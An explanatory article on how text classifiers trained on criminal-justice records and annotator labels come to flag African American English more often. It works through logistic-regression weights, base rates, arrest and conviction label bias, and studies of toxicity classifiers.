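# Demographic bias in text classifiers trained on criminal-justice data

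## How a text classifier comes to accuse someone wrongly

A text classifier is a computer program that scores how well a piece of writing fits a category, such as "spam" or "threat", and flags the writing when the score passes a set level. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted. When the category is a crime, or a sign of one, the examples can come from police, court and prison records. Some groups make up a far larger share of those records than of the population. A classifier trained on the records can learn how such a group writes along with the behaviour its developers want to detect. It then flags innocent members of that group more often than other innocent people, a kind of difference that researchers call demographic bias.

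### From a message to a decision

Suppose a school runs every message through a classifier for threats, and a teenager there writes to a friend about a basketball video game, "I'm finna kill him in 2K tonight". "Finna" means "about to".

*Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes one of the simplest designs. The program first turns the message into features, which are properties of the text that it can count. In this example, each feature is the presence of a particular word. Each feature has a weight, a number set during training that is positive if the feature is evidence for the category and negative if it is evidence against. The program adds up the weights of the words it finds, adds a constant, and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). With invented values, the constant might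 be −4.0 and the weights 3.0 for "kill", 0.8 for "tonight", 0.9 for "finna", and zero for every other word. The message contains all three words, so its total is 0.7 and its score is 0.67. If the program flags any score above a threshold of 0.5, it flags this message.

The weights come from training. Developers collect texts and label each one "threat" or "not a threat", and the classifier learns to reproduce those labels. The program starts with weights of zero, scores a text, compares the score with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for every text in the collection. A score of 0.67 therefore measures how closely a message resembles the texts labelled "threat", regardless of who labelled them or why. Neural networks also learn from labels and produce a score, but they form their own features instead of using a list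 of words, so a developer can't simply look up the weight for "finna".

A classifier's flag has no consequences until somebody acts on it. The Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a case from Tennessee. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle, the software her school used to monitor pupils' accounts, flagged the message. A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, and officers arrested her that same morning. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother called the remark wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had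 treated it as "a teachable moment".

Dialect played no part in that case, but the steps from word to score to arrest are the same. A false positive is an innocent text or person that the classifier flags. It becomes a false accusation when someone with power over the person acts on the flag, and how often that happens depends as much on the institution as on the software. Lurye also reports that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's mental health law.

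### Four ways to count the errors

The base rate is the share of scanned texts or people that belong to the category. Recall is the share of those true cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of texts or people outside the category that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts or people that belong to the category.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern wrong flags. The false positive rate is the chance that an innocent pupil will be flagged. A head teacher who has received a flag needs the precision, which is the chance that the flag is right. Both change with the threshold. Raising it tends to produce fewer false positives but miss more true cases, according to Google's machine-learning guide for developers.

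Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when the thing being searched for is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of the 100.

### African American English

The word "finna" belongs to African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Linguists have regarded AAE as a system with its own rules since William Labov's work in 1972 (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*), but people outside linguistics often take it for careless English. AAE is usually compared with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools, courts and publishers favour.

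Habitual "be" is a good example of such a rule. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not merely that she is singing now. APiCS Online's *African American English*, a survey chapter in an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, shows how exact the rule is. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical as a statement about churches in general, but the same construction doesn't work for one particular pool, because a pool stays in one place and can't be there only from time to time.

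AAE can also leave out the copula, the form of "to be" that links a subject to its description, as in "she fun", though "I'm" and "it's" almost always keep the verb. "Finna" probably comes from "fixing to" or "fitting to". *Finna*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses both origins and suggests that the source phrase refers to something more immediate than "going to" does. One reader of the post recalled hearing "I'm finna get lunch" in Chicago.

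Many American dialects use "ain't" for "isn't" or "hasn't". Its use for "didn't", as in "he ain't leave", seems to be unique to African American English (AAE), according to *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, part of the University of Oregon's ORAAL resource. "Ain't" often appears with a second negative word, and the two together express one negation. For example, "I ain't doing nothing wrong", quoted from De Timmerman and colleagues, means "I'm not doing anything wrong".

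Forms like these can reveal race or class to a program that has no record of either. People learn to speak from those around them, and in the United States race and income have long shaped who lives near whom. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* traces most of present-day AAE to the 20th century, when Black Americans moved in large numbers during the Great Migration and settled in segregated urban neighbourhoods. APiCS Online links the variety to working-class speakers in particular.

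Software can find these forms fairly easily. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn (2025) detects "ain't" by searching for its spellings, and habitual "be" by using the word and the parts of speech around it. De Timmerman and colleagues asked language models to find five grammatical features of AAE in 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. The best model's average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 out of 1. A threat classifier isn't told to look for dialect, but the experiment shows that a program can detect it from the words.

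Dialect is still an imperfect guide to race, because some African Americans don't speak AAE and some people who aren't African American do. ORAAL describes a continuum along which people use more or fewer of the dialect's features. De Timmerman and colleagues' 100 excerpts came from interviews in which AAE speakers talked with someone they knew well, yet 37 contained none of the five features. If a classifier reacts to dialect, comparing average error rates for Black and white writers can therefore understate the harm to those who use AAE most.

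### A link without a cause

In Standard American English (SAE), the teenager's message would be "I'm about to kill him in 2K tonight". If "about" and "to" have weights of zero, the total falls from 0.7 to −0.2 and the score falls from 0.67 to 0.45, so the classifier no longer flags the message. Two texts with the same meaning in different dialects are a matched pair. Because only the dialect differs, the change in score is the effect of dialect.

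The invented weight on "finna" reflects a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not come from the behaviour that the developers want to detect. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise favourable film reviews. It puts a positive weight on "Spielberg" because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. His name is not praise, so the classifier would score a review of a bad Spielberg film too high.

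Ordinary training easily produces such weights. Jurafsky and Martin work through a single training step on a favourable review that contains three positive words and two negative ones. The step raises the weights for both kinds of word, from zero to 0.15 and 0.10, because both occur in a text with a favourable label. The negative words lose their positive weight only after further training on unfavourable reviews that are full of them. Similarly, the weight for "finna" needs to be corrected by training on harmless messages that contain the word, so it stays too high if the training set has plenty of threats with "finna" and hardly any such messages.

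Routine testing may not expose the fault, because developers usually test a classifier on texts they held back from the same collection, where, as Wang and Culotta point out, the same link holds. The spurious weight may even improve the test result.

Evidence of dialect bias should come from testing the classifier itself as well as inspecting its training data, because a classifier may not rely on every correlation in that data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence contradicts the other. The odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. To find out whether models used surface patterns like this, they had a language model remove the patterns while preserving the meaning, then measured whether the predictions changed. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten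 patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six.

Criminal-justice data can create a spurious correlation in two ways. The first is label bias, where labels are wrong or missing more often for one group than for another, for instance because police watch one neighbourhood more closely. The second is sampling mismatch, where the positive and negative examples come from populations that differ in more than the behaviour to be detected. For example, the threats might come from arrest files and the harmless messages from university students.

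### Why most flags for a rare offence are wrong

Dialect bias adds to a difficulty that affects everyone a classifier scans. Suppose Groups A and B each contain 100,000 people, 100 of them offenders. A classifier finds 80% of the offenders in each group, but its false positive rate is 1% in Group A and 2% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 99,900 | 99,900 |
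| Offenders flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Innocent people flagged | 999 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 3.8% |

An innocent person in Group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group A, but in both groups more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Group A has 999 innocent people for every offender, so even 1% of the innocent people outnumber the offenders by about ten to one. Even if the classifier caught every offender, precision in Group A would rise only to 9.1%. Accuracy figures show almost none of this. Accuracy is 99% in Group A and 98% in Group B, and a program that flagged nobody would score 99.9%.

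*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives the general rule. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, is how many times more likely a classifier is to flag an offender than an innocent person. At least half of the flags are correct only if this ratio is at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. With one offender per 1,000 people, the ratio must be at least 999. The imaginary classifier's ratio is 80 in Group A and 40 in Group B. To reach 999 at the same recall, it could flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 innocent people in a group, a false positive rate of 0.08%.

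Pollanen writes about the risk scores that US courts use before trial, which are based on a defendant's record, not on anything the defendant wrote. The outcome these scores predict is less rare. Where 3% of released defendants are rearrested for violence, a tool needs a ratio of about 32, and Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6.

A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but causes the classifier to miss more offenders. Suppose it cuts the false positive rate in Group A from 1% to 0.1% and recall from 80% to 40%. The classifier then flags 40 offenders, misses 60, and flags about 100 innocent people. Precision rises, but only to 29%, so most flags are still wrong.

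Companies rarely publish figures from real systems. Lurye reports that Gaggle sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Its precision was still much higher than in either imaginary group, but Gaggle looks for signs of self-harm as well as violence, so its base rate is probably higher than one in 1,000.

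It also matters whether an error rate is measured per message or per person. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 innocent messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Errors caused by a person's everyday grammar are not independent. They are concentrated among the same writers, whose messages all start with scores closer to the threshold.

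The gap between Groups A and B arises even though both contain the same number of offenders. (Where base rates differ, measures of fairness begin to conflict.) Pollanen proves a related result for tools that count entries in a person's record. If heavier policing leaves more entries on the records of innocent people in one group, the tool's best possible precision is lower for that group, even when both groups offend equally. The proof assumes that offenders in the two groups have similar records. If heavier policing also adds entries to offenders' records, the gap may narrow.

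Small differences in how likely innocent people are to match a system's indicators can greatly change how many of them it flags. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks everyone against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. If an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If the chance is 0.6%, the same calculation gives about 1,400.

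## What arrest and conviction records measure

The earlier example used a made-up weight of 0.9 on "finna." In practice, the size of such a weight would depend on where the labels come from, and a label taken from a criminal record results from many decisions made before any developer sees it.

### From an act to a record

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes law enforcement as a funnel. All offences enter at the top, and some drop out at every stage. Police learn of an offence when somebody reports it or officers discover it. An officer may then make an arrest, issue a fine or give an informal warning. Some arrests lead to charges, and some charges lead to a conviction.

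Many offences never enter arrest or conviction records because nobody reports them. According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), which presents the US government's annual survey of crime victims, police learned of 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property crimes. The share was 73% for robbery but only 40% for simple assault, meaning an assault without a weapon or serious injury. Some victims fear reprisals, and others think the police wouldn't or couldn't help. Both reasons are likely to matter more in some neighbourhoods than in others.

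Which offences police discover depends on whom they watch and stop. It is usually hard to tell whether two groups behaved alike, but phones can record how fast people drive. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

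A guilty plea can create a conviction before anyone has checked the evidence. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) describes defendants in Harris County, Texas, who pleaded guilty to drug possession before a laboratory had tested what the police found on them. The later tests led to 157 exonerations. Black people made up 62% of those exonerated and 20% of the county's residents. In a 1990 Dallas case, Michael Phillips, a Black man, pleaded guilty to raping a white girl after his lawyer told him no jury would believe him over her. DNA testing cleared him in 2014.

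The database can add errors. The Harris County court records that Zilka and colleagues analysed leave out anything from other jurisdictions, and the compiler guessed from surnames who was Hispanic. Police can enter a name in a gang database without any charge or verdict.

To train a text classifier on these records, developers must also turn information about a person or an incident into labels for pieces of writing. If they label every message by people with convictions as positive, a message about dinner gets the same label as a threat. Using a verdict to label a statement as a lie requires a similar inference.

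### How unequal arrest becomes a weight

Suppose that 2% of people who speak a certain dialect commit an offence, as do 2% of everyone else. Police arrest 50% of the offenders who speak the dialect and 25% of the other offenders. If everyone arrested gets a positive label, 1.0% of the dialect's speakers and 0.5% of everyone else are labelled positive.

In the logistic classifier described earlier, the total z is the natural logarithm of the odds that the label is positive, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a positive label. If dialect is the only feature, training sets the constant to the value that fits people who don't speak the dialect, ln(0.005/0.995), or −5.29. For people who do speak it, the total should be ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60. The weight on dialect is therefore the difference, about 0.7.

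The weight is roughly ln 2, or 0.69, because the police caught dialect speakers at twice the rate of other speakers. The 2% offending rate barely affects it. Adding other words as features doesn't remove the weight, as long as those words are equally good evidence of offending in both groups and positive labels remain rare.

The teenager's message about the basketball game scored 0.45 in Standard American English. A weight of 0.69 on dialect would raise that to 0.62, enough to flag it. This bias arises even though everyone with a positive label in this example was guilty. It comes entirely from offenders the police didn't catch, more of whom speak the standard variety.

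A real difference in behaviour would produce the same weight, about 0.7, if 2% of dialect speakers and 1% of everyone else offended and police caught them all. Nobody can tell from the weight or the arrest records which of the two cases produced it. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police.

Testing the classifier against more arrests doesn't show how well it predicts crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) demonstrates this with simulated people, some of whom live in a heavily policed neighbourhood. A model trained on arrests can use the neighbourhood to predict accurately who will be arrested again, but this doesn't mean that those people are more likely to commit crimes. In this simulation, leaving out the neighbourhood gives a better prediction of behaviour. A text classifier could use dialect in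 the same way.

Zilka and colleagues estimated how much bias such tests can miss in four risk-scoring tools that courts and other agencies use. They calculated scores for 10,000 people from the Harris County records, then compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. They then added the offences that police had probably missed, using national surveys to estimate how often an offence leads to arrest in each group. When they matched people on this fuller record, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11%.

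The researchers simulated the missing offences and had to assume how to distribute them among individuals. The gap between Black and white people persisted when the researchers varied those assumptions. Results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because the victim survey had too few Hispanic cases. None of the four tools takes text as input, so the study is evidence about arrest labels rather than dialect. Its results also mean that an audit that treats arrests as a true measure of offending can make a biased tool look nearly fair.

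### Drug arrests in Oakland

The gap between conduct and arrest is easiest to see for drug offences, because anonymous health surveys ask people about drug use directly. Gross and colleagues cite a 2018 federal survey in which 12.0% of white and 13.7% of Black Americans had used illegal drugs in the previous year. From 1980 to 2007, police arrested Black people for drug crimes at 2.8 to 5.5 times the rate for white people. If the two groups used drugs at equal rates throughout that period, the calculation above gives a weight between 1.0 and 1.7. The calculation treats dialect as a perfect marker of race, so the real weight would be lower.

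Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied what happens when software learns from such records. They combined the national drug-use survey with a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a map. Adjusted for population density, the estimates were fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations as in the areas outside them.

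Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, it picked the squares where it predicted the most crime and where police would send extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

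They also tested whether the patrols could distort later data. In a simulation, they increased recorded crime by 20% in every targeted square, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between its forecasts for the targeted squares and for the rest of the city grew day by day.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records start at 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day the police patrol the neighbourhood with more recorded crimes and find one crime there. After 100 days the totals are 111 and 10. If residents of both neighbourhoods also report one crime a day, the totals are 211 and 110. The ratio between the totals falls from about 11 to about 2, but the true ratio is 1. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) concludes from a mathematical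 model that residents' reports weaken this feedback loop but can't remove it unless someone also corrects the incoming data. A text classifier would create a similar loop if police investigated the people it flagged and the resulting arrests became labels for its next version.

The Oakland study supports only limited conclusions. It applied national survey results to a single city and, as the news outlet The Markup (2021) points out, used no forecasts that PredPol had actually issued. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Two years later, the company's founders published a study of Los Angeles. According to The Markup, they found that people of colour were arrested at about the same overall rate whether software or human analysts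 chose the locations. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was fair, since analysts often work from the same records as the software.

### Violent crime

PredPol rightly replied that the bias in an arrest record depends on the offence. Police have little discretion over whether to investigate a murder, and they don't usually discover murders by searching people on the street. Some researchers therefore regard arrests for violence as a nearly unbiased measure of who commits it.

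*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out evidence that racial differences in arrests for violence do not come from policing alone. The racial mix of offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violence, and earlier studies found that Black offenders known to the police were, if anything, less likely to be arrested than white ones.

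Fogliato and colleagues then tested it on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of these incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
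| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery, the label bias is in the opposite direction. If both groups committed robbery equally often and police arrested them at these rates, a classifier trained on the arrests would give a marker of Black speech a negative weight of about −0.64.

Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each place, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points lower for Black offenders. To explain the low arrest rates in such places, the researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims,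 and that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

Fogliato and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the offender's race from the circumstances of the crime, but found no stable answer. White offenders were more likely to be arrested in some subsets of the data, particularly when the victim was white. For rape and simple assault with a Black victim, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested. The data also cover only incidents that police knew about, and count most Hispanic people as white. So developers can't apply a single correction to violent-arrest labels, and one borrowed from drug arrests could make the labels worse.

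The records reflect more than policing. Homicide figures are hard to attribute to policing alone, because a killing usually leaves a body regardless of when police patrol. Gross and colleagues, who are critical of the police, write that Black Americans are more than six times as likely as white Americans to be homicide victims, and that most killings involve people of the same race. They regard the high homicide rate as a major cause of the high number of Black people convicted of murder.

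Poverty and place account for at least part of such differences. Tapp and Coen found 23.4 serious violent victimisations per 1,000 people in households with incomes below $25,000, compared with 5.7 in households earning between $100,000 and $199,999. The rates for Black and white respondents were much closer, at 11.2 and 8.6. The survey can't include homicide, and it counts victims rather than offenders. A classifier that detects a dialect associated with working-class neighbourhoods may partly be detecting the effects of poverty and place. The link between dialect and crime in the labels would then be real, but the way people speak would not be its cause.

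### When the conviction is wrong

Conviction labels can be racially biased even though a conviction requires more evidence than an arrest, because wrongful convictions don't fall evenly across racial groups. The National Registry of Exonerations collects known cases of US defendants who were convicted and later cleared. Of 3,200 exonerations between 1989 and August 2022, 53% were of Black people, who make up 13.6% of the population. From these cases, Gross and colleagues estimate in a report for the registry that an innocent Black person is seven times as likely as an innocent white person to be convicted of a serious crime. The ratio is about seven and a half for murder, almost eight for rape and 19 for drug crimes.

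Those ratios cover the whole population, but someone training a classifier also needs to know how often the convictions are wrong. Black people make up 55% of murder exonerees and 40% of prisoners serving time for murder. The ratio of the odds, (55/45) ÷ (40/60), is 1.8, so a Black person convicted of murder is about 80% more likely to be innocent than anyone else convicted of it. For sexual assault, a Black prisoner is more than three times as likely to be innocent as a white one. Both estimates assume that innocent prisoners have the same chance of exoneration whatever their race. If Black prisoners find it harder to clear their names, the true gap is larger. Black murder exonerees did wait longer, about 16 years on average compared with 13.

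The causes differ by crime. For rape, the main cause was white victims mistakenly identifying Black strangers, though DNA testing before trial now prevents most such errors. In murder cases, police misconduct was more common when the defendant was Black (58%) than when the defendant was white (38%). The Registry also lists 259 people whom police framed for drug crimes, often by planting drugs, and 87% of them were Black.

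More recent totals show the same broad pattern. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 147 exonerations for 2024, 87 of them of Black people. According to an extract in Levy's blog post *April 14* (2026), the Registry had found 97 for 2025 by April 2026, including 31 in which no crime had taken place. Annual totals depend heavily on which scandals are under review. In 2022, 99 drug exonerations came from one Illinois county, most of them connected to one Chicago police sergeant and his team.

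These errors are catastrophic for the people wrongly convicted, but their effect on a classifier's weights is probably modest. If 5% of one group's murder convictions and 2.8% of another's were wrong, a ratio of 1.8, the extra false labels in the first group would add only about 0.02 to the weight on its dialect, compared with 0.69 in the arrest example. Drug convictions may be worse, since planted evidence and faulty field tests can account for a large share of the cases in one place. In general, though, missing offenders distort a classifier more than wrongful convictions do.

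### When the comparison texts come from elsewhere

Even if conviction records are perfectly accurate, a classifier trained on them can be biased, because convictions supply only the positive examples. Developers must get the negative examples from another source, which can create a sampling mismatch between the two groups of texts.

Suppose the positive examples are texts by 1,000 people with convictions, all of them guilty, and 60% of these people use a certain dialect. The negative examples are texts by 1,000 people from a convenient source, such as a university or an online forum, and 10% of them use that dialect.

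| | Convicted authors | Comparison authors | Odds of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the dialect | 600 | 100 | 6 to 1 |
| Don't use it | 400 | 900 | 4 to 9 |

Dividing 6 by 4/9 gives an odds ratio of 13.5. The weight on dialect is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.6, which would raise the basketball message's score from 0.45 to 0.92. Unequal arrest would have as large an effect only if police caught offenders who speak the dialect at more than 13 times the rate of other offenders.

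The weight comes from the choice of comparison group and does not measure how often dialect speakers offend. If the developers had drawn their negative examples from people with the same backgrounds as the convicted authors, 60% of both groups would have used the dialect, so the odds ratio would have been 1 and the weight zero.

In real data the two problems overlap. The 60% might result from heavier policing, more offending in poor neighbourhoods, or both. A developer who receives only the finished dataset can't tell how much each contributed.

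### From a group to one speaker

Suppose that two groups really do offend at different rates and the labels record every offence correctly. In a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 speak a dialect, and 2% of them have committed an offence, compared with 1% of the other 90,000.

That twofold difference would stand out in a table of crime statistics, but 9,800 of the 10,000 dialect speakers are innocent. If police suspected everyone who spoke the dialect, they would be wrong 98% of the time and still miss 900 of the city's 1,100 offenders. Pollanen's likelihood ratio measures how little the dialect reveals. 18.2% of offenders and 9.9% of innocent people speak it, a ratio of 1.8. For a flag to be right at least half the time in this city, the ratio would have to be about 90.

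If the rates really differ, dialect is weak evidence, and a classifier that gives it a small positive weight will make slightly better predictions on average. But as with the basketball message, even a small weight can decide the outcome for a text near the threshold. When that happens, the software flags a teenager because of how other people who talk like him have behaved.

A group's average rate may not hold for a particular member, because it combines many different circumstances. Knowing more about the person's own circumstances can lead to a completely different estimate. In the arrest data from Tennessee, race appeared to matter a great deal across the state, but hardly at all once the city was known.

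## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

Most of the evidence on how text classifiers treat African American English (AAE) comes from toxicity classifiers, which online platforms use to find insults, hate speech and other abuse. Their labels come from paid annotators rather than police or courts. The annotators, usually online workers, read a post and choose a category such as "offensive". Researchers have focused on these classifiers partly because anyone can download the labelled posts. The studies show how a classifier can come to penalise a dialect, but arrest or conviction labels might produce a larger or smaller effect.

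*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity classifier made by Alphabet's Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers don't hear it as an insult.

A single matched pair like this can't show how often dialect changes a score. To measure that, researchers needed thousands of posts in each dialect, but social media accounts rarely state a user's race or dialect.

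### Inferring dialect from a map

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, took tweets from 2013 that recorded the sender's location and used US census data to look up the racial make-up of each place, in areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these figures for each user. After they removed retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

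Location alone is too crude, because people in a mostly Black neighbourhood don't all write alike. Blodgett and colleagues therefore built a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each of four census groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian). Each vocabulary gives every word a probability. The model assigns each word in a tweet to one of the vocabularies, updates the probabilities, and repeats this 300 times. The chance that it assigns a word to the Black-aligned vocabulary is proportional to how common the word already is in that vocabulary, multiplied by (b + 10c)/(n + 10). Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, b is how many of them are currently in the Black-aligned vocabulary, and c is the Black share of the population where the user tweets.

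The census figures count for as much as ten words of text, so a tweet's wording can outweigh its neighbourhood. If c is 0.6 and the tweet has ten other words, the fraction is 0.3 when none of them are in the Black-aligned vocabulary and 0.8 when all of them are.

The results matched what linguists knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as probable in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the others. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common among users of the Black-aligned vocabulary as among users of the white-aligned one. For that comparison, the researchers included only users whom the model placed in one group with at least 80% probability, a cut-off that several later studies adopted.

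The researchers called the census figures only a "rough proxy" for a user's background. Twitter users also weren't representative of AAE speakers. According to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Black, Hispanic and younger people were over-represented in Twitter's early years.

### Two studies from 2019

Three years later, two teams used this model to check the datasets that researchers were training toxicity classifiers on. The classifiers they built are now out of date, but later work still relies on their findings.

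Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets. Annotators had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. In both, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labelled toxic. The correlation with AAE was 0.42 for the "offensive" label and 0.35 for "abusive", where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

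The team then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied its most common toxic label.

| Collection | Label wrongly applied | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These error rates also count hate speech that a classifier called merely offensive or abusive, so the rate at which harmless AAE tweets were flagged could be well below 46%. The first classifier also mislabeled 7.9% of the toxic white-aligned tweets as harmless, but only 1.1% of the toxic AAE ones.

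Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Its error rates imply that annotators had labelled about 92% of the AAE test tweets offensive, so it could achieve high accuracy on them by calling nearly all of them offensive.

How the tweets were collected helps to explain that 92%. The collection's makers searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech terms. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that some of those words are common in AAE, so the search brought in too many AAE tweets. (Davidson had helped to create the collection.) The search mostly missed everyday AAE tweets without a listed word, which could have corrected the classifier's weights. Training on threats from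 arrest files and harmless messages from students has much the same fault.

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple logistic classifier of the kind described earlier on each of five datasets. They ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language was mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. The table gives one category from each dataset.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
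|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| US online workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Online workers, about half in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The activists were feminists and anti-racism campaigners, yet the classifier trained on their labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Across the five datasets in this comparison, the only category that clearly went the other way was racism in the first classifier, which flagged 0.1% of Black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist. Most of its training examples of racism were anti-Muslim. These figures are shares of all tweets rather than false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse.

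### Grammar, swearing and reclaimed slurs

A classifier might flag an AAE tweet because of its grammar, a swear word, or a reclaimed slur (one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility). Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate these causes. They trained two BERT classifiers on the collections that Sap and colleagues had used and ran them on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be AAE. They then replaced the swear words and slurs in about 6,000 of the tweets with milder words.

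| Classifier's label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first collection) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (second collection) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (second collection) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Much of the fall in "hateful" probably comes from a single reclaimed slur. Sap and colleagues had found that the words with the highest weights for "hateful" in the second collection were forms of the n-word ending in "-a" or "-as", which many Black speakers use in a friendly way.

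Even after the rewording, the first classifier labelled 64% of these tweets offensive, compared with 28% of the full 50,000. One classifier labelled the reworded tweet "Nah you my man bruh" offensive, and the other labelled it abusive. Some of the remaining flags may come from imperfect editing, since only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets that Harris and colleagues checked by hand had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that removing swear words reduces flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on which replacements they chose.

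To test grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for phrases typical of AAE, such as "finna", "he be" and "ain't nobody". The first classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets with such phrases offensive, about the same share as in the full set. They concluded that grammar had little effect. But the full set was also in AAE, so the test can't show how the classifier would have scored the same messages in Standard American English (SAE). It is also impossible to fully separate grammar from profanity, since "his ass" is both a swear word and a grammatical construction.

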